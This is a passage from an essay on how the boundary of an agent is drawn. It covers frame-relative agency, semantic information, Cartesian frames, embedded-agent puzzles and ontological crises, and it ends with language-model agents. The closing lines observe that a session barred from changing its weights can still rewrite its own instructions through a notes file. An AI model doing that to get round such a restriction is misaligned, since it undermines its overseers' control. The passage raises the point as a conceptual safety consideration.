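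Their method requires dividing variables into two kinds, and this division does look arbitrary in the stronger sense. Ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, depend on one another in ways set by "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without these labels, and that the method finds an agent in one drawing but not the other, even though nothing about the mouse has changed. The paper avoids the problem by defining goal-directedness without the labels, so the fault was in one definition and not in the idea of an agent. Kenton and colleagues also offer a way to assign the labels, by running the same situation many times. A change counts as a change in a mechanism only if it lasts through all the trials, so that the mouse can learn about it, but this test requires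 someone to decide how long a trial lasts.

The argument also moves from some cases to all of them. Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible frames give different answers about the source of action in some cases, and about adaptivity in many systems. They conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. This is reasonable if it means that we have to choose a frame before measuring anything, but it doesn't follow that the answer always changes with the frame. An adult who hears that the shop has moved will walk to the new address, and it is hard to think of a plausible frame in which that person isn't an agent. Abel and colleagues say they have not yet formally defined a frame or proved their claim, so nobody knows how many systems are as clear-cut as this.

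Sometimes the answer stops depending on the observer once we specify the question fully. "Is a thermostat adaptive?" has no answer as it stands, for the reason Zadeh gave. If we ask instead whether it switches the heater on when the room cools from 21 to 17 degrees, every observer will get the same answer.

### Variables, interests and observers

People may mean three different things when they say that agency depends on an observer. One is that whether we find a boundary, such as the one at the hand in the case of the stick, depends on the variables in our description. If we include the pressure on the palm but leave out the sound of the tapping, we will miss one of the ways the floor affects the person. Nobody has to be watching for this to be true, since a bump in the floor would send the same jolt up the stick even if nobody had ever described it.

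The variables worth including depend on someone's interests. If we want to predict whether a person with a stick will trip, we should include the stick, but we can leave it out if we want to predict which language they will speak. The person also has an interest in not tripping, so the interests need not be those of a spectator.

Some things are true only because observers exist. A stick, for example, is a museum exhibit only if people treat it as one. If agency were like this, nothing could have been an agent until something regarded it as one. That observer would presumably have to be an agent too, and so need its own observer, unless agents can make themselves agents by describing themselves. Abel and colleagues' examples show that agency depends on variables and interests, but none shows that it depends on observers in this way.

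### What survives a change of boundary

Jiang's work shows how to distinguish claims that depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn from claims that don't. Programs that learn to play video games usually shrink the screen image before processing it. We can count the shrinking as the agent's first step or as the environment's last one. The program runs identically either way, but a standard theoretical quantity, the best total reward obtainable from each situation, may change, because the full image can contain details that the small one lacks.

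Jiang also describes a case in which the best behaviour changes. In a simplified version, a game ends in either a red room, where the left door wins, or a blue room, where the right door wins. Earlier moves can raise the chance of the red room from 50 to 90 percent. A player who can see the colour always wins, so the earlier moves don't matter. If a processing step removes the colour, the best plan is to make the red room as likely as possible and then take the left door, which wins 90 percent of the time.

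Suppose a program contains this colour-removing step and follows that plan. The program is optimal if we count the step as part of the environment, but not if we count it as part of the agent, because another agent in its place could have won every time. Its winning rate is 90 percent wherever we draw the boundary, and anyone can measure that rate by running the program many times.

The same problem affects mathematical guarantees about learning. In Jiang's smallest example, two situations are equally likely, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the program can only predict 0.5 for both. Only one action is available, so the average reward is always 0.5. If we draw the boundary so that the agent receives both situations as the same input, the prediction is correct and the standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If we draw it so that the two inputs differ,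 the prediction is wrong in each situation and the guarantee drops to −0.5, which is useless because the reward is never negative.

Jiang fixes this with assumptions that refer to situations only through the program's own predictions, averaged over data that the program could encounter. The guarantee is then 0.5 wherever the boundary lies. In exchange, the theorem now compares the program with the best that its own set of possible predictions can achieve, rather than with an ideal player.

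These results cover only a simple kind of disagreement, in which people accept the same chain of processing steps and the same rewards but disagree about where to cut the chain. People who disagree about the variables themselves would need another way to compare their claims.

### Can the system draw its own distinctions?

We could try to remove the observer by letting the system do its own coarse-graining. A lock, for example, opens for any key with the right teeth, whatever the colour of the handle. Treating red and blue keys with the same teeth as equivalent therefore reflects how the lock responds to them, not just what is convenient for an observer.

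*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) bases an account of agency on *internal coarse-graining*, in which the system itself, rather than an outside observer, determines which differences matter. The signalling molecules in a cell can combine in an enormous number of ways, but their binding rules determine which differences between them have any effect. The account also requires the coarse-grained variables to constrain the details in turn. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a fall in oxygen. When experimenters reversed that pattern, the bacteria evolved to weaken the response.

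| System | Merges its own detailed states | Merged states constrain the details | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | no | no | no |
| Network that compresses data | yes | no | no |
| Watt governor | no | yes | no |
| Large language model | yes | yes | no |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | minimally |
| Human | yes | yes | yes |

Language models meet both conditions, but Horibe and Suzuki exclude them because people set the objective that shapes them. A bacterium, they argue, generates its own constraints to maintain itself. This distinction needs more defence, because natural selection shaped the bacterium's responses before it existed. If an agent's constraints can still be its own after an outside process has shaped them, we need to know why this isn't also true of training.

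Somebody still has to choose which effects on the lock count. A black handle gets hotter in the sun than a white one and warms the lock slightly, so the lock merges nothing if every physical effect counts. It ignores colour only if somebody decides that the opening of the door is the effect that matters. The account also needs a boundary before the internal coarse-graining can start, because it begins with the detailed states of "the system". Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge that the measures they suggest for detecting all this remain external evaluations.

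### What does a system need to know to survive?

An agent's own survival could determine which effects matter. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define *semantic information* as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. To find it, they imagine scrambling the connection between the system and its environment and checking whether the system becomes worse at surviving.

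If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year. If we move hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean, they are about as strong an hour later as they would have been otherwise. But if birds have hidden food for the winter and we move them to random places in the forest, more of them will die. The birds rely on their memories of where the food is, while rocks and hurricanes contain little or no information that helps them persist. Requiring a self to have such information therefore excludes the rock, which requiring only a Markov blanket would not do.

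In their simulation, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle place starts out knowing where the food is. This knowledge amounts to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. The agent can eat food that is up to one place away, so it gains nothing from knowing which of the three middle places holds the food. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or within reach. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives 1.37 bits. Scrambling the other 0.95 bits does not harm the agent's survival. The three middle places are merged because the agent survives equally well whichever of them holds the food, not because an observer finds the merger convenient.

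But someone still has to say what counts as existing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy, a standard they stress is "exogenously determined by the scientist". They also note that humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a system could meet the standard without remaining the same thing, which is a serious gap in a definition of a self. Still, they apply one standard to everything from rocks to galaxies instead of inventing a goal for each system, and they think it may be possible to derive a standard from the system's dynamics.

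The measure also requires a division into system and environment, a timescale and a starting distribution. For example, a bird's memory of its hidden food is worth almost nothing over one minute. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing all three to maximise semantic information. This avoids one defect of Krakauer and colleagues' measure, which always favours the largest system. A system that includes everything has no environment to have information about, so its score is zero. However, two of the food-seeking agents in separate worlds together have 2.74 bits, so maximising the amount would count them as one agent, just as it merged the coins in Oslo and Lima. Dividing by the total information gives a tie, with 0.59 for each agent and for the pair.

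### Choosing the most efficient boundary

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* rules out such pairs by requiring that a system not split into parts that evolve independently. Among the systems that remain, it selects the boundary and the internal variables by their efficiency. One measure of efficiency is

$$\chi = \frac{W}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

where $W$ is the work that the system does towards a goal and $I_{\text{irr}}$ is the information that it irreversibly processes. If we leave out variables that the system needs to control its surroundings, $W$ falls. If we include irrelevant ones, the system has to process and erase noise, and $I_{\text{irr}}$ rises. The best boundary should therefore be neither too small nor too large.

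The paper also uses a second ratio, $\kappa$, the work done per unit of information that the system preserves, and requires the boundary to maximise both ratios. Such a boundary may not exist. Suppose that one boundary gives 10 joules of work with 2 units of information erased and 10 preserved, while another gives 10 joules with 5 erased and 4 preserved. The first has the higher $\chi$ (5 against 2), but the second has the higher $\kappa$ (2.5 against 1). To choose between them, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each ratio.

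The goal comes from outside as well, since the paper describes intelligence as efficiency at work "aligned with externally specified goals". For a cyclist talking on the phone, the best boundary may include the bicycle if the goal is to travel and exclude it if the goal is to hold a conversation. The user also chooses the scale and how far ahead to count the work. The paper calls the identification of the system "a fundamental modelling decision". Optimisation makes the choice of boundary systematic, but the quantity we optimise still depends on the observer's interests.

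### Is it enough if observers can translate?

Perhaps we don't need to remove observers, as long as each can express the others' variables in terms of their own. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. It gives conditions that guarantee one agent's hidden variables are a function of the other's.

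Suppose a dozen cameras photograph a tossed coin, and Alice explains the pictures with one variable, the face that landed up. Each picture alone reveals the face, and once we know it, the remaining differences between the pictures, such as specks of dust, are unrelated. Bob uses some other variable that also makes the pictures unrelated once we know it. We can therefore calculate Alice's variable from Bob's, whatever else Bob's contains. If Bob's variable left the face uncertain, the pictures would still be related, because they all show the same face.

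This works without a shared vocabulary, and the theorems still hold approximately if the conditions hold approximately. If several separate views of the scene each reveal where the grasshopper is, people who model the scene in very different ways may still be able to translate between their variables for its location.

However, the two observers have to agree on what they are predicting. A camera and a thermometer produce different observations, so the guarantee doesn't cover two people who each use one of them. The observers also need to divide the observations into parts, such as the separate photographs in this example. Even then, a suitable variable may not exist. If two clerks each copy down the coin's face and make a mistake one time in ten, nobody can be certain of the face from either note alone, so the face meets the conditions only approximately. Even a perfect translation wouldn't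 show that we had found an agent, since people can also translate each other's words for clouds. Wentworth and Lorell offer a way to make a description independent of any particular observer, but it still depends on choices about what to predict and how to divide the observations.

### Does physics supply a coarse-graining?

A general objection to these proposals is that physics alone doesn't determine a coarse-graining. In classical mechanics, if we track the exact probabilities of all the positions and velocities in an isolated gas, their entropy never changes. It grows only if we merge nearby states into cells, and the laws don't determine how large the cells should be. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure existence by entropy, so their measure depends on this choice. Rovelli likewise notes that we need a coarse-graining even to say that the world has a direction in time.

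The objection is correct, but physics still makes some choices of variables much better than others. Rovelli's large-scale variables have to be ones that we can access, but they also have to approximately determine their own future, and whether they do depends on the gas. The gas's volume, energy and number of particles are enough to predict its pressure an hour from now, whereas the present speeds of every hundredth molecule are not. An observer who started with those speeds would discover this when the predictions failed.

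The laws of physics don't determine how accurate a prediction has to be or how far ahead it should reach. After 300 minutes, each room in Simon's building is a quarter of a degree from the building's average. Someone who can tolerate an error of 0.3 degrees can treat the whole building as one unit, while someone who can tolerate only 0.1 needs two. They draw different boundaries, but each can work out the other's from the same equations.

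## What difference does the choice of boundary make to an embedded agent?

Where an agent draws its own boundary may affect how it acts, because the boundary determines what the agent thinks it controls. By contrast, people who divide Simon's building differently can still agree about every temperature in it.

### Two robots with one program

Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots that have had the same experiences and run the same program. Suppose the robots play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each must cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

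Suppose two robots run the same program on the same inputs and play a prisoner's dilemma. If each robot draws its boundary around its own body, it treats the other's move as part of the environment, unaffected by its own choice. Defecting then earns one point more whatever the other robot does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect and get 1 point each. If each robot draws the boundary around both bodies, only two outcomes are possible, because the same program with the same inputs makes the same move. Cooperating then gives each robot 2 points and defecting gives each 1, so both cooperate.

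Both calculations use the correct payoffs, but they differ in what they hold fixed when the robot's move is varied. If someone jammed one robot's motors, the other robot would carry on, but if someone changed the program they share, both would behave differently. So what the agent controls depends on whether it is a token (this robot) or a type (the program that both robots run).

Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over its exact copies, and that this control drops off sharply as copies become less alike, but they don't know how this would work. We could try measuring control by the probability $p$ that the other robot makes the same move. Cooperating then gives $2p$ points on average and defecting gives $p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$, so cooperating is better if $p$ is above 3/4. But this treats prediction as control. Stained fingers predict lung cancer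 without causing it. Similarly, two strangers might make the same move nine times in ten because they grew up in the same town, and it is far from clear that either controls the other.

### Why an agent might take the smaller bill

Even an agent with no copies can have trouble separating itself from the world. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. This is easy for a dualistic agent, which treats its action as an input and compares the results. An embedded agent's program is part of the world it reasons about, so it may be able to work out its choice in advance. If it is certain that it will take the $10, it gives taking the $5 a probability of zero, and calculating the expected payoff given that it takes the $5 requires dividing by zero.

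An agent that chooses by proving things about itself can do worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. If there were a proof of $P$, the agent would find it, given enough time, and take the $5.
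2. The first half of $P$ would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if we can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then we can prove $P$.
5. So there is a proof of $P$, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

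People don't make this mistake, but Demski and Garrabrant don't think anyone yet understands how we avoid it. From outside the problem, we can easily see that a different agent would do better. But imagining different agents in the same situation already divides the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work".

### How a coarser description can remove a choice

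A Cartesian frame represents this division as a table, with a row for each of the agent's options. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Amy, who may have a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch and may wear red or yellow socks. Suppose Amy chooses the socks and a canteen chooses the lunch.

| | Sandwich | Spaghetti |
|---|---|---|
| Red socks | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
| Yellow socks | $w_3$ | $w_4$ |

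A description that leaves out socks merges $w_1$ and $w_3$ into one world, $u$, and $w_2$ and $w_4$ into another, $v$, so both rows become $(u, v)$. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as the same act, since they lead to the same result whatever the environment does. The table therefore shrinks to one row, and Amy no longer has a choice. If we leave out lunch instead, the two columns become identical, and Amy alone determines which world occurs.

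Adding detail to a description can also remove an agent's ability to observe a fact. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives the example of an AI that has to say whether a number is prime. It can guess, or it can work out the answer, which makes it hot. In this theory, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has a third that gives the first one's result when the fact is true and the second one's result when it is false. Take the options "guess prime" and "guess not prime". If the description leaves out heat, working out the answer is the required third option. If the description includes heat, it isn't, because both guesses leave the AI cool, so the AI can't observe whether the number is prime even though it can still work out the right answer. This is an odd use of "observe", but it means that an agent's inputs, like its options, can depend on the level of description.

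Frames also make it clearer what the two robots disagree about. If we write CD for the world where the first robot cooperates and the second defects, there are three tables to consider:

- *One body:* the rows are the first robot's two moves, and the columns are the second robot's.
- *A team of two independent bodies:* there are four rows (CC, CD, DC and DD) and one column.
- *The shared program:* there are two rows (CC and DD) and one column.

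We can get the other two tables from the team's table. Moving the second robot's choice into the environment, which Garrabrant and colleagues call *externalizing*, gives the table for one body. Dropping the options where the robots' moves differ, which they call *committing*, gives the table for the program. In their theory, an agent controls a fact if one of its options guarantees it and another rules it out. The program controls whether both robots cooperate. A single body doesn't, because it can rule this out by defecting but can't guarantee it.

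The theory doesn't determine which table a robot should use. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents a frame as one way of dividing the world, not as a basic feature of it. Swapping the rows and columns gives another frame, in which the canteen is the agent and Amy is its environment.

Frames make some boundary questions less important. We needn't decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of their mouth or the words, because frames describe only what the speaker can make happen, which includes both. But control still depends on which possibilities we include. Someone who can carry an umbrella or leave it at home controls whether they carry one. If we add the possibility that a meteor destroys the Earth before they are born, they no longer control anything, because none of their options affects that world. They can still guarantee that they carry an umbrella if there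 is no meteor.

Using a frame also means assuming that the agent could take any option in its table. If an agent can prove what it will do, only one of those options is logically possible, as with the $5 and $10 bills. According to *Category-theory-first approaches*, how to connect frames to uncertainty about logic is a major open problem.

### Can a goal survive a new theory of physics?

An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't keep track of every atom. Demski and Garrabrant think it needs a model of large things, such as tables and chairs, and more detailed models to switch to when the first isn't accurate enough. These models may contradict each other. A contradiction can be harmless, as when a law for the rooms in Simon's building is wrong for the first few seconds, or it can mean that one of the models needs correcting.

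Replacing a model causes a further problem if the agent's goal refers to things in the old model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an "ontology" is the agent's model of what its world contains. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it may be unable to tell how well it is meeting its goal.

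De Blanc proposes translating the goal. If $U$ gives the value of each state in the old model, and $\phi$ maps each state in the new model to one in the old, then $U(\phi(s))$ gives the value of a new state $s$. If the map splits a new state between several old ones, we average their values. To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible.

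He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs matched the new ends to the old ends, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1, and every other cell has a value of 0.

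The result is less clear if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. The same map then gives a value of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the middle one. This translation is reasonable, but it is harder to say that this is what the agent wanted all along. The agent can recognise the ends of the corridor in both models, but the cells between them all look alike.

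De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent has the same sensors and actions in both models, so it can't help when a new model moves the agent's boundary.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people rarely face such a crisis because everything we value exists only in high-level models. People who wanted a warm house didn't have to revise that goal when physicists adopted quantum mechanics. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem helps to explain why temperature is a good variable for stating a goal. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is like the coin's face in the photographs: widely separated regions all share it, and once we know it, the details of one region give us no further information about the others. The theorem therefore guarantees that temperature carries over to any other model it covers. It gives no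 such guarantee for the path of a single atom, because other regions contain no information about that path.

But scientists usually replace a theory because some of its predictions were wrong, in which case the guarantee may not apply. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes this work as a "first answer" to whether an alien mind might divide the world into concepts that ours can't express.

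Demski and Garrabrant also ask what happens to values when the high-level model changes. Survival is one such value. New physics doesn't change someone's wish to be alive next year, because the wish was never about keeping particular atoms together. But if a machine could copy that person, they would have to decide whether it is enough for one of the two to survive.

### Doing without an agent

We could avoid these choices by not separating the agent from its environment. Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

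The essay's main example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls during the night, the builders replace them and still finish the house in the blueprint. The optimising system is the whole chamber, including the bricks. A patch of ground with a tree is also an optimising system, because the tree grows back if someone cuts it off at the base. A satellite isn't one, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. A rock on a beach isn't one either, because although it stays in one piece, it doesn't move towards any smaller set of configurations. This definition excludes the rock more easily than Markov blankets did.

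Another example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If we overwrite the estimate with 3 while the program is running, it still reaches the right answer. The program printed in the essay doesn't recover from every number, although the essay claims it does. Overwriting the estimate with −3 leads to the negative root, and overwriting it with 100 makes the estimates grow without limit. The definition lets us check such a claim because we can test where the basin ends without deciding which part of the computer is the agent.

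Flint treats the division between agent and environment as a matter of degree. When a robot is moving a vase, we can easily tell the two apart, and slight damage to the robot can stop the process. A tree doesn't divide into one part that optimises and another that is optimised. The question of whether a person's liver is an optimiser may have no answer, just as it makes little sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

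When we treat the two robots and their payoffs as one system, we can describe how that system behaves, but we can no longer ask what either robot should do. A robot deciding whether to cooperate needs to know what would happen if it did something else. The definition also includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions include simple cases like this, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. Flint suggests that being easy to redirect may be closer to agency. A tiny change to a robot's memory can give it a new target that it pursues just as reliably, but no tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else.

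Flint's definition removes the boundary between agent and environment, but it still depends on the level of description. In classical mechanics, two different exact states of a closed system never become the same state. If we release the ball from two different places, it comes to rest at the same spot, but the heat from its motion leaves the molecules of the valley in different states. The set of final states is smaller than the set of starting states only if our description ignores those molecules.

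### Memory and records

Recent formal work shows that what we include in an agent also affects how much it can learn. Lewandowski and colleagues model an agent as an automaton that always has less capacity than its world. They define its *interactivity* as its ability to keep behaving in ways that are complex but predictable from its past experience. They prove that the agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent of any size that seeks interactivity does worse if it stops learning. If we count a person's notebook as part of the person, their capacity rises even though they have learned nothing new.

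Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, study observers made of classical particles. To specify an observer, they choose a physical system and then choose which differences between its states count as its record. Suppose the observer and the object are one particle each, with positions $q_S$ and $q_B$ and momenta $p_S$ and $p_B$. One interaction that the theory allows is

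$$q_S' = q_S + q_B, \qquad p_B' = p_B - p_S$$

with $p_S$ and $q_B$ unchanged. The observer starts at position 0 with an unknown momentum. Afterwards, its position equals the object's position. If the observer's record is its position, it has measured the object's position exactly. If its record is its momentum, it has learned nothing, because its momentum is the same as before. The particles and the interaction are identical in both cases.

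The object's momentum has also changed by an amount that depends on the observer's momentum. An observer whose record is its whole state knows how large this change was, but still doesn't know the object's momentum. It could instead record the object's exact state by exchanging states with it, but repeating the measurement would then give a different result. Gonda and colleagues prove that if measurements have to be repeatable and the observer has only partial information about its starting state, it can learn at most half of the object's variables, even with a complete record of its own state. They also find that observers face stricter limits when predicting an object's future than when working out its past. These results are for a toy theory with simple interactions, but they show that observers inside a fully deterministic world can still be unable to learn some things about it.

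### Which part of a language-model agent is the agent?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to decide on actions, such as running code or sending an email. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that such systems struggle to meet four conditions that anything must meet before we can call it an agent:

- identifiability: we can tell what is part of it and what isn't;
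- continuity: it remains the same agent from moment to moment within a run;
- persistence: it remains the same agent across separate runs;
- consistency: its description and its actions don't contradict each other.

They give four reasons: the model stores nothing between calls, generates words partly at random, can respond very differently after small changes in wording, and interacts with the world only through text. In the simplest case, with one prompt and one reply, they find it unclear how to distinguish the agent from the model, the user's prompt or the environment the text describes.

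At least three things could count as the agent. The first is the *weights*, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model responds. The second is a *session*, which is one run of the model together with the text accumulated so far. The third is a session together with its tools and stored notes.

| Candidate | Does it change during a run? | Does it outlast the run? |
|---|---|---|
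| Weights | no | yes |
| Session | yes | no |
| Session with tools and notes | yes | the tools and notes can |

The weights persist, but Perrier and Bennett hold that something that never changes isn't an agent. The same weights can also run many sessions at once, each with a different task. A session changes, and its text serves as a memory, much as the beads did in Michie's machine. The complaint that these agents have no lasting state is therefore strongest if we draw the boundary around the weights. Perrier and Bennett reply that adding text doesn't give the model itself a memory, and that users can shorten, rearrange or rewrite the text. A session's boundary therefore lets in more outside influence than a person's, which in Critch's terms is high infiltration. Including the notes within the boundary lets the agent persist between runs, but if two sessions write to the same file, the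 two agents overlap.

The choice matters if two sessions play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they have the same weights and the same prompt, and each independently cooperates with probability $c$. The average score for each is

$$2c^2 + 3c(1-c) + (1-c)^2 = 1 + c$$

Anyone who can change the weights or the shared prompt should therefore make $c$ as high as possible. But given the weights and the prompt, one session's move provides no further information about the other's, so a session that counts only its own move as under its control will do better by defecting. The choice of boundary changes the answer even though the sessions, unlike the two robots, don't always make the same move.

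For practical purposes, we can often choose the candidate boundary that fits the task. Ending a session stops one run, while retraining the weights changes how later sessions behave. Neither removes a mistaken instruction from a notes file that other sessions will read.

### Do we need a definition?

Some people who work on AI safety say they aren't confused about what an agent is. They can point to plenty of agents, and they accept that the category has borderline cases, as most categories do. In their view, agents are a loose group of things that learn and plan to reach narrow targets, and it is more useful to study the dangerous properties of particular systems than to argue about whether a thermostat is an agent. We can often deal with a thing without settling its exact boundary, as when we feed Tibbles the cat without deciding which hairs are part of her.

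This is a good reason not to spend much time on thermostats, but the two robots aren't borderline cases. Everyone in this debate could agree that they are agents and still disagree about where each one ends. The robots' scores depend on that boundary, because it determines whether each robot controls one move or two.

The objectors can answer that they prefer safety methods that don't need an exact boundary, and some such methods exist. An engineer can stop a session from sending emails by removing its access to the email account, without deciding whether the agent is the session or the weights. But to prove that an agent will never modify itself, the engineer has to specify whether the agent includes its notes, because a session that isn't allowed to change its weights can still write itself new instructions in its notes.
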